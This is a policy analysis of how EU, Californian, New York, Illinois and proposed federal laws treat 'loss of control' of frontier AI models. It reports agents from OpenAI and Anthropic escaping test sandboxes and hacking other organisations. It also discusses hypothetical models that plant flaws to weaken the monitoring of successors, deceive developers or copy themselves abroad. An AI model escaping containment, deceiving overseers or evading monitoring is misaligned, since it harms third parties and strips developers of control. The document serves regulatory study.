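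Article 55 of the AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. These duties apply whether or not a company signs the code, so Meta has them just as Google does. Signing gives a company an agreed way to show that it has met them, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that providers can rely on the safety chapter for this purpose. A company that has not signed must show by other adequate means that it complies. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must use other means for transparency and copyright.

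The phrase "loss of control" appears in the code but not in Article 55, which refers to systemic risks in general. The recital on systemic risk, which uses the Bletchley wording about control, indicates what the legislators had in mind, and the code's appendix cites that recital when it introduces the four specified risks. A company that had not signed the code could leave loss of control out of its assessment without breaching a provision that names it, but it would have to persuade the Commission, and ultimately a court, that the risk fell outside the Act, which the recital would make hard.

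The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in August 2025 that the Commission was relying in the meantime on alerts from a panel of independent scientists, whose members it was still recruiting. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the 60 members on 1 June 2026, two months before the enforcement powers took effect. The panel can still send the Commission an alert about a model by a simple majority, and this can lead to demands for information, tests of the model or corrective measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

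The Commission can now do these things itself, and can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, called the Commission the world's most prominent regulator of AI. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that an American address does not put a company beyond the Commission's reach, and that refusing a request for information or blocking a test "is finable on its own". The Commission had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026.

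The European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control with weapons, cyber offence, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The phrase had earlier appeared in a voluntary code, and by then the Commission was using it to describe what the law requires companies to address.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

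That summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, which became the first test of the Commission's new powers. On 31 July, two days before those powers began, officials said they were already in talks with both companies, Reuters reported (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

Formal requests for information followed. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the scientific panel that the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she did not name any company. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape from, external evaluation, and the monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports this speech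 and another that Virkkunen gave in Dublin five days later. In Dublin she said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", a line that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes in full.

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) was the first to report that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Both had also signed the code, which evidently did not spare them detailed questions.

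Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of the two companies and might open them that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

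The officials also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU. The answer matters legally because a systemic risk under the Act must have a significant impact on the EU market. An agent that broke into a few American companies might have shown exactly the behaviour the code describes without meeting that test.

### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

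The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers who spoke to Euronews doubted that the Act covered them. On a plain reading they have a strong case, because the legislators wanted to protect laboratories from product regulation and testing a model is a clear example of research.

According to the people who spoke to Bloomberg, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission would then be examining whether a provider with models on the European market had a working system for managing their risks, rather than regulating the experiment itself. An agent leaving its sandbox would be evidence that the provider had no such system.

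The code supports this reading. Its first recital applies risk management to the whole life of a model, "including during development" before release, and its incident reporting covers the same period. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted these terms when they signed the code. Taken at face value, the code would have given each company five days to report a serious breach once it knew that its model was involved. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law it explains, and the legislators said in July 2026 that codes have limited legal effect. If the Act excludes testing, a company that did not follow the code would have broken a voluntary commitment but not the law.

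The Commission has two better arguments. The first is that, under the Act, testing in real-world conditions falls outside the exemption, and attacks on a live company's servers took place in such conditions. But the Act's wording refers to a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned these attacks. The second argument depends on the facts. If the agents ran on a model that was already on sale, or on a version of one, the testing did not take place before the model reached the market, and the exemption would not cover the company. The code treats versions of a model with fewer safeguards as part of the same model, which would make it easier to link the agents to a model already on sale.

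If the companies win, the EU would still learn about many such episodes, but later. A provider that wants to sell the model afterwards has to report its test results to the AI Office, and any near misses should inform its assessment. The main gap would be models that a company uses internally and never sells, because nobody would have to file a report on those in Europe, even if they escaped repeatedly.

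## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, including models they never sell. The requirement comes from SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of SB 53's definitions, including the phrase "loss of control".

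### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent severe harm and let the state's Attorney General sue those who did not. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models and asked it for a framework, according to the California State Assembly's September 2025 analysis of SB 53.

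The group reported in June 2025. Its near-term priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic AI risks. The group's report also discussed loss of control, and Stix and colleagues see SB 53's mention of loss of control as an echo of that discussion.

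Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, also wrote SB 53, which put the group's recommendations into law. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill (California Legislature floor analysis). The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, reported that bills in New York and Michigan were shifting from liability towards transparency at the same time, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047.

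SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about risk, missing an incident report or breaking its own safety framework, but not because its model hurt people. The idea of a duty of care survives only in the legislature's findings, which say that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". Findings explain a law's purpose and impose no duties. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, which SB 53 does not change.

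Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, blames lobbying by technology companies for the loss of safety and liability provisions. The drafts partly support this. The July 2025 version, which the California State Assembly called "light-touch", still required annual audits from 2030, but amendments on 5 September removed them. The bill also got stricter in how it defined a catastrophe. The July version set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the final law counts more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

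### Which companies SB 53 covers

The statute, archived in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two groups of companies. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a general model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. SB 1047 used the same threshold, and Newsom signed SB 53 despite his earlier objection to judging models by size. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

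Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and the fines apply only to them. A start-up that had spent heavily on training but sold very little would have to report a model that escaped and killed someone, but the penalty clause would not apply if it failed to report.

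The threshold may also miss smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training, a problem the Carnegie Endowment discussed. Legislators conceded in their findings that such models might need a separate law later, and they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

### Catastrophic risk and the model's own conduct

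Most of SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
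- acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user"

The weapons clause is about misuse, and the clause on evading control is about active loss of control. The oversight clause covers some of both. A criminal might tell an agent to steal and then leave it alone, or an agent might start stealing without anyone intending it. Both cases meet the definition, because the test is whether anyone was supervising. A regulator would not have to establish whether a person intended the theft, which could be very hard.

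The oversight clause is narrower than the SB 1047 clause it was based on, which applied to conduct with "limited" human oversight. A company whose staff glanced at an agent's log once a day could argue that it had meaningful oversight. The damage threshold also doubled, from $500 million to $1 billion. The clause on evading control, however, broadens the scope, because SB 1047's list of harms had no equivalent. It covers evading the user as well as the developer, so an agent that ignored the firm using it could meet the definition even if its developer could still switch it off.

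Passive loss of control, a slow handover of decisions to software, mostly falls outside the law because it would be hard to call it a single incident, however much damage it did. The law also excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, so a model that evaded control during a lawful military operation would probably not be covered.

### Models that get round their overseers

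A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that addresses ten subjects, including cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. The tenth is catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

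A company might use its newest model to write the code that will train the next one, and the model might plant a flaw that makes its successor harder to monitor. If the result could be catastrophic, the company has to describe how it assesses and manages that sort of risk. It could write that engineers check a sample of the model's code every month. As long as they did the checks, the company would meet this duty even if a monthly sample were far too little to catch a careful model, because the law sets no minimum.

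The company must then send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential.

California's law has no research exemption like the one that may protect OpenAI and Anthropic in Europe. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. It is unclear whether running a model in a test counts as "internal use", which the statute does not define.

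### Four kinds of critical safety incident

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and the result is death or bodily injury.
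2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. People lose control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The statute does not define "loss of control", which appears in the third kind of incident, so it is unclear whether a loss that people can reverse would count. The injury requirement makes the missing definition less important, but it produces odd results. If a warehouse robot running on a frontier model ignores a command to stop and breaks a worker's foot, that is arguably a reportable loss of control. It is not a reportable loss of control if a model copies itself to rented servers abroad and stays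 there for a month without injuring anybody.

The runaway copy might still be reportable under the fourth kind, which requires no injury, depending on whether the model had deceived its developer. A model that hid its plan from the monitoring system might qualify, while one that used a password somebody had left unsecured might not. Deceiving a user or another company is not enough. The developer must also judge whether the episode demonstrated a *materially* increased risk of a catastrophe, and it has an obvious interest in concluding that it did not.

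SB 1047 set a lower threshold because it did not require an injury. The EU's code also sets a lower threshold when a model exfiltrates its own weights, since no injury is required in that case either.

People inside the company may notice such behaviour long before it injures anyone, so the whistleblower rules matter. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. A product engineer who happened to see a model hiding its work would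 have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 preserves.

### How New York came to adopt California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, before California finalized SB 53 (Gluck, 2025, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). That version was tougher than SB 53. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it would have barred developers from releasing some models, which neither state's final law does.

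It also defined reportable events more broadly, without requiring the developer to find that the model had deceived it. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), a "safety incident" was either a known case of critical harm or an incident that provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of such harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its whole text with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the compromise she negotiated with the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, which replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of the original provisions. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*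 (2026).

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reproduces California's definition of catastrophic risk and its four kinds of incident almost word for word, so "loss of control" entered New York law with California's injury requirement.

New York's findings, however, leave out loss of control. California's legislators had written that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. New York's finding ends at "catastrophic risks". The cut doesn't change anyone's duties, but a court that wanted to know whether legislators had malfunctions in mind would find an explicit answer in California's text and only an implied one in New York's.

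The drafts of both states' laws show where legislators gave ground.

| Point | Earlier text | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| California: supervision of a harmful model | "limited" human oversight (SB 1047) | "no meaningful" human oversight |
| California: audits | Annual, from 2030 (SB 53, July 2025) | None |
| California: human toll of a catastrophe | More than 100 deaths (SB 53, July 2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
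| New York: what a developer must report | Evidence of increased risk of critical harm | California's four kinds of incident |
| New York: release of dangerous models | Ban in some cases | No ban |
| New York: maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York also changed which companies count as large developers. The first version covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A laboratory that spent that much but had no revenue would therefore no longer count as large. The first version also covered some cheaper models derived from a frontier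 model, if their computing cost was above $5 million. The final version covers only models above the threshold of 10^26 operations.

In other respects New York's law is stronger than California's. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred. New York's frameworks must describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each subject, while California's must describe how it "approaches" each one. A company needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to send its internal-use summaries on its own schedule. Large developers must also register with this office, disclose their owners and pay its costs.

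The new office can also make rules, and it may consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. Such requirements might let New York, without new legislation, ask about incidents that hurt nobody. Companies would probably argue that the office cannot use them to widen the statute's definition of an incident.

### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, quickly. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first amendment on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill ten days later by 52 votes to 5, and the House followed on 27 May by 110 to 0. Republicans co-sponsored it in both chambers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July.

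The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also match California's, including the clauses on oversight and evading control. An earlier Illinois bill had findings in California's style, but SB 315 has none, so the words "loss of control" appear only in its list of incidents, with the same requirement of death or bodily injury.

The Illinois law adds the audit requirement that California had dropped. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to mandate independent third-party safety audits of frontier models. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy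 of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor reports on whether the company substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor does not have to judge whether the model is safe or whether people could stop it, so the term "safety audit" overstates what these audits cover. In the earlier example of the company that samples its model's code once a month, an auditor would check that the sampling took place. This would still be useful, because no other American state has anyone outside the company checking that it follows its framework.

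The three laws compare as follows.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause on control in "catastrophic risk" | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Same | Same |
| "Loss of control" as an incident | Only with death or bodily injury | Same | Same |
| "Loss of control" in the findings | Yes | No | No findings |
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
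| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
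| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as apparently coordinated and as moving American regulation towards something like the EU's AI Act. The laws' shared definitions support the claim of coordination. The comparison with the EU goes too far, because none of the three states gave its officials a power like the European Commission's to take a dangerous model off the market.

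### What the companies wanted

OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025, while Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the legislature's final vote. Opponents mostly objected to separate state rules or the cost of particular duties, rather than to the bill's coverage of loss of control.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, made the constitutional case against such laws in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy 2025). The paper argued that proposals like those in California and New York risked imposing costs far beyond the states' borders that greatly outweighed the local benefits. It held that Congress should govern the national market for AI, and states should police harmful uses within their own territory. Perault and Ramaswamy may not have intended it, but this would leave loss of control entirely to Congress, because a state that polices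 only harmful uses has nobody to pursue when a model causes harm that no user wanted.

The complaint about costs across state borders is also somewhat weaker now. Much of the burden would have come from fifty different definitions, and the three states have settled on one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model. A company still has to track three deadlines and three agencies, but it can use largely the same framework and the same test for incidents in all three states.

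While New York was discussing its bill, the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to liability and independent audits. It argued that original developers cannot oversee every use of their models and that compulsory audits would add inflexible costs without improving safety. It also said that the EU's code lets providers choose internal assessments over external ones, though the code allows this only in limited cases. Illinois adopted compulsory audits anyway, but only as a narrow compliance check.

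In August 2026, after its own models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had an obvious reason to sound responsible after the attack, but it is unusual for a regulated company to ask for a stricter version of a law less than a year after fighting it.

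### The first year of SB 53

Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anything about them until January 2027, when it starts issuing annual anonymized summaries. New York's summaries start in January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Enforcement should be easier to see, because only the Attorney General can seek a fine and must do so in court.

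The Hugging Face attack was the first prominent test of the law, and the law did not cover it, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener told the local news site that this was a mistake. An attack like this can fall outside all four kinds of incident in the law. If nobody is injured, the kinds on stolen weights and loss of control do not apply, and damage far below $1 billion does not count as a catastrophe. The fourth kind is deception, but an agent can break into another company's servers without deceiving its developer in the sense the statute requires.

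Other parts of the statute may still apply. A large developer must manage the risk of models circumventing oversight during internal use and must follow its own framework. If a company's framework promised to keep test agents inside a sandbox and one escaped, the Attorney General could argue that the company had broken the law, even though the escape itself was not reportable. The case would depend on the exact promise, and a company that had promised less would face less legal risk.

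On 18 November 2026 Newsom's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Mandatory standards would be a real change from SB 53, under which each company sets its own. Eight days earlier the Carnegie Endowment had published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California should implement the law. One of its 13 authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had helped to lead the state's working group. The report argues that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The copying by New York and Illinois supports this claim.

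### Does disclosure change what companies do?

Critics of all three laws say that companies can disclose a great deal without changing what they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation quoted the working group's own warning that "Transparency alone is insufficient" in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), which argues against using California's law as a national model. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, whereas the EU can fine a model provider up to 3 percent.

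Ryan (2026) makes a different objection in *When the Guardrails Come Off*, that disclosure rules are "only as durable as the institutions" that receive the information. Ryan wrote this after the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company refused certain military contract terms. California's Office of Emergency Services had no such conflict with the companies, but it would need people who could read a summary of a model's attempts to evade monitoring and tell whether the company's response was adequate. SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports but gives it no power to order a company to act on them.

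Some people who are usually wary of regulation defend the laws. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules, and argues that it holds developers to their safety commitments. Before 2026, a company that quietly dropped a promise from its safety policy risked only bad publicity. California now requires companies to publish and justify significant changes to their policies, and can fine them for breaking promises still in force.

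The laws can also be defended on political grounds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice, while stricter bills failed. California's history fits this, since the choice in 2025 was between a disclosure law and another veto. This is a good explanation of why the laws are weak, but it doesn't show that they work.

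The Hugging Face attack is poor evidence on whether these laws work, even though OpenAI had been subject to SB 53 for months. A law with heavy liability might not have prevented the attack either, because OpenAI did not intend it and had strong commercial reasons to avoid it. But the attack did expose a fault in the reporting rules. Compulsory reporting should be especially useful for loss of control, since the first signs usually appear inside the company. All three states lose much of this benefit because they don't require a report of loss of control until there is an injury or proven deception. Legislators could fix this without licences or technical standards by requiring reports whenever a model acts outside its developer's control in a way that raises the risk of serious harm. New York passed a similar requirement in June 2025.

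## Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress could override all three state laws with a single statute, because a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Republicans in Congress and the White House have pursued preemption since the spring of 2025, and a few Democrats joined them in June 2026. By early December 2026 they had not passed a statute, and SB 53 was still in force. The early proposals would have removed the state rules without replacing them, while the 2026 bills would substitute federal duties, some of them stricter than California's.

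### The moratorium of 2025

The first attempt was a moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republicans' budget package, on state AI laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have kept states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Its backers first wanted it to last ten years, then offered five. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

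At the time, SB 53 was still a bill and New York's RAISE Act was waiting for the governor's signature. Because both regulate AI models, the package would have kept California and New York from enforcing them until 2030 at the earliest. It would not have replaced them with any federal duty on catastrophic risk.

The margin is weaker evidence of senators' views on frontier laws than it seems, because the moratorium also covered hiring software, deepfakes and chatbots for children, and a senator who cared only about those had reason to vote against it. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the opponents.

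In November President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Alvarez (2025) reports in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that House Republican leaders considered putting preemption in the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, which makes it attractive for a measure that cannot pass alone, but preemption was left out of that bill too.

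### The December 2025 order and the lawsuits

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It ordered the Justice Department to set up a litigation task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

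An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this point within days. The order could defeat SB 53 only if a judge found the law unlawful, or if the FCC adopted a standard that overrode it and the courts accepted that the FCC had the power to do so. The FCC standard was the only possible replacement for state law in the order, and the order did not require the standard to cover catastrophic risk.

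States continued to pass AI laws after the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its law the following May. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. The administration also pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

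The administration had more success in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a law based on giving notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may not be the only reason for the change, since Colorado had already postponed the act once. But a state that expects a long fight with the Justice Department may prefer to rewrite its law, which gives the federal government what it wants without a need to prove its legal theory.

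xAI also sued California over a law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to suspend the law, and the case went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). This is not a frontier safety law, but a win for xAI could help a company that wanted to challenge SB 53, which also works by making companies publish things.

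In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The statement is about the accuracy of AI systems, so it would be hard to apply to SB 53, which has no rules on what models should say.

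### The White House framework of March 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a federal law. It asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and said that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. It also said that states should not penalise developers for unlawful acts by third parties using their models, but asked Congress to leave states' generally applicable child-protection laws in place.

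SB 53 and its counterparts would fall under the first recommendation because they regulate developers. The recommendation about third parties would matter less for loss of control, because the harm comes from the model's own conduct and there may be no third party to blame.

The White House was unlikely to propose a strict federal replacement for the state laws. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House has been sceptical of any approach that imposes strict requirements on companies. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

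### The House bills

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking abilities persuaded her.

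The draft would have barred states for three years from adopting or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on the use and deployment of AI. It would have preempted the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office said that these laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

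This time the state laws would have had a fairly close replacement. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft's requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports largely followed the state laws. The draft gave companies 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but it added licensed outside verifiers who would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate.

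On 23 July the sponsors introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with a preemption clause that covers fewer subjects. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at "closely related" state statutes and names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The word "new" leaves some doubt, because California could argue that its law was already in force and so imposes nothing new. The sponsors' summary would be the main evidence against that argument.

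| Point | California's SB 53 | House draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years |
| Must an incident cause harm? | Yes, except for deception | No | Not for loss of control or deception |
| Model that deceives its developer | Reportable in some cases | Not included | Reportable in some cases |
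| Outside checks | None | Licensed verifier every six months | Annual audit, plus ongoing assessment of the very largest |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | Same, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |

The FRONTIER Act keeps the clause in the state laws on a model evading control. It also lists loss of control as a reportable incident, apparently without the states' requirement that someone be hurt. Incident reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so an office named for security would handle a model's own behavior, as in Britain.

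It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that none of the three states has. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding.

The outside verifiers would apply a loose standard, accepting a developer's precautions if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could use this standard to justify a great deal of risk. Still, the verifiers would have to judge the precautions themselves, while even the Illinois auditors only check whether a company did what it promised.

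### The Senate draft

In September 2026, the Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, were working on a tougher bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of a draft that would override state AI laws and create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

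They had published no text, so it is unclear exactly which state laws the override would cover. If it covered laws on frontier developers, SB 53 would be replaced by a duty like the one in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. It is less certain that this duty would cover loss of control. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which are usually cases of misuse.

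### One national rule

Supporters of preemption say that letting each state write its own rules costs too much, may produce contradictory requirements and lets one state govern a national industry. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues from experience with other digital technologies that such a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

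For frontier laws, the patchwork is still mostly hypothetical because the three state laws are so similar. New York requires nothing that Illinois forbids, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually satisfy all three. None of them blocks a model's release. The commerce argument would be stronger against a state that did, because people in other states would lose the model without having had a vote.

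A better argument is that the federal government can do things that states cannot, such as ordering a model stopped nationwide. The Institute for Law & AI adds that without a new statute, officials who want to restrain a developer must use powers that Congress never designed for frontier AI and that give the company no due process. These are reasons to pass a federal law, but they don't by themselves justify cancelling state laws. The two are linked because Republican sponsors want preemption in return for accepting duties on developers.

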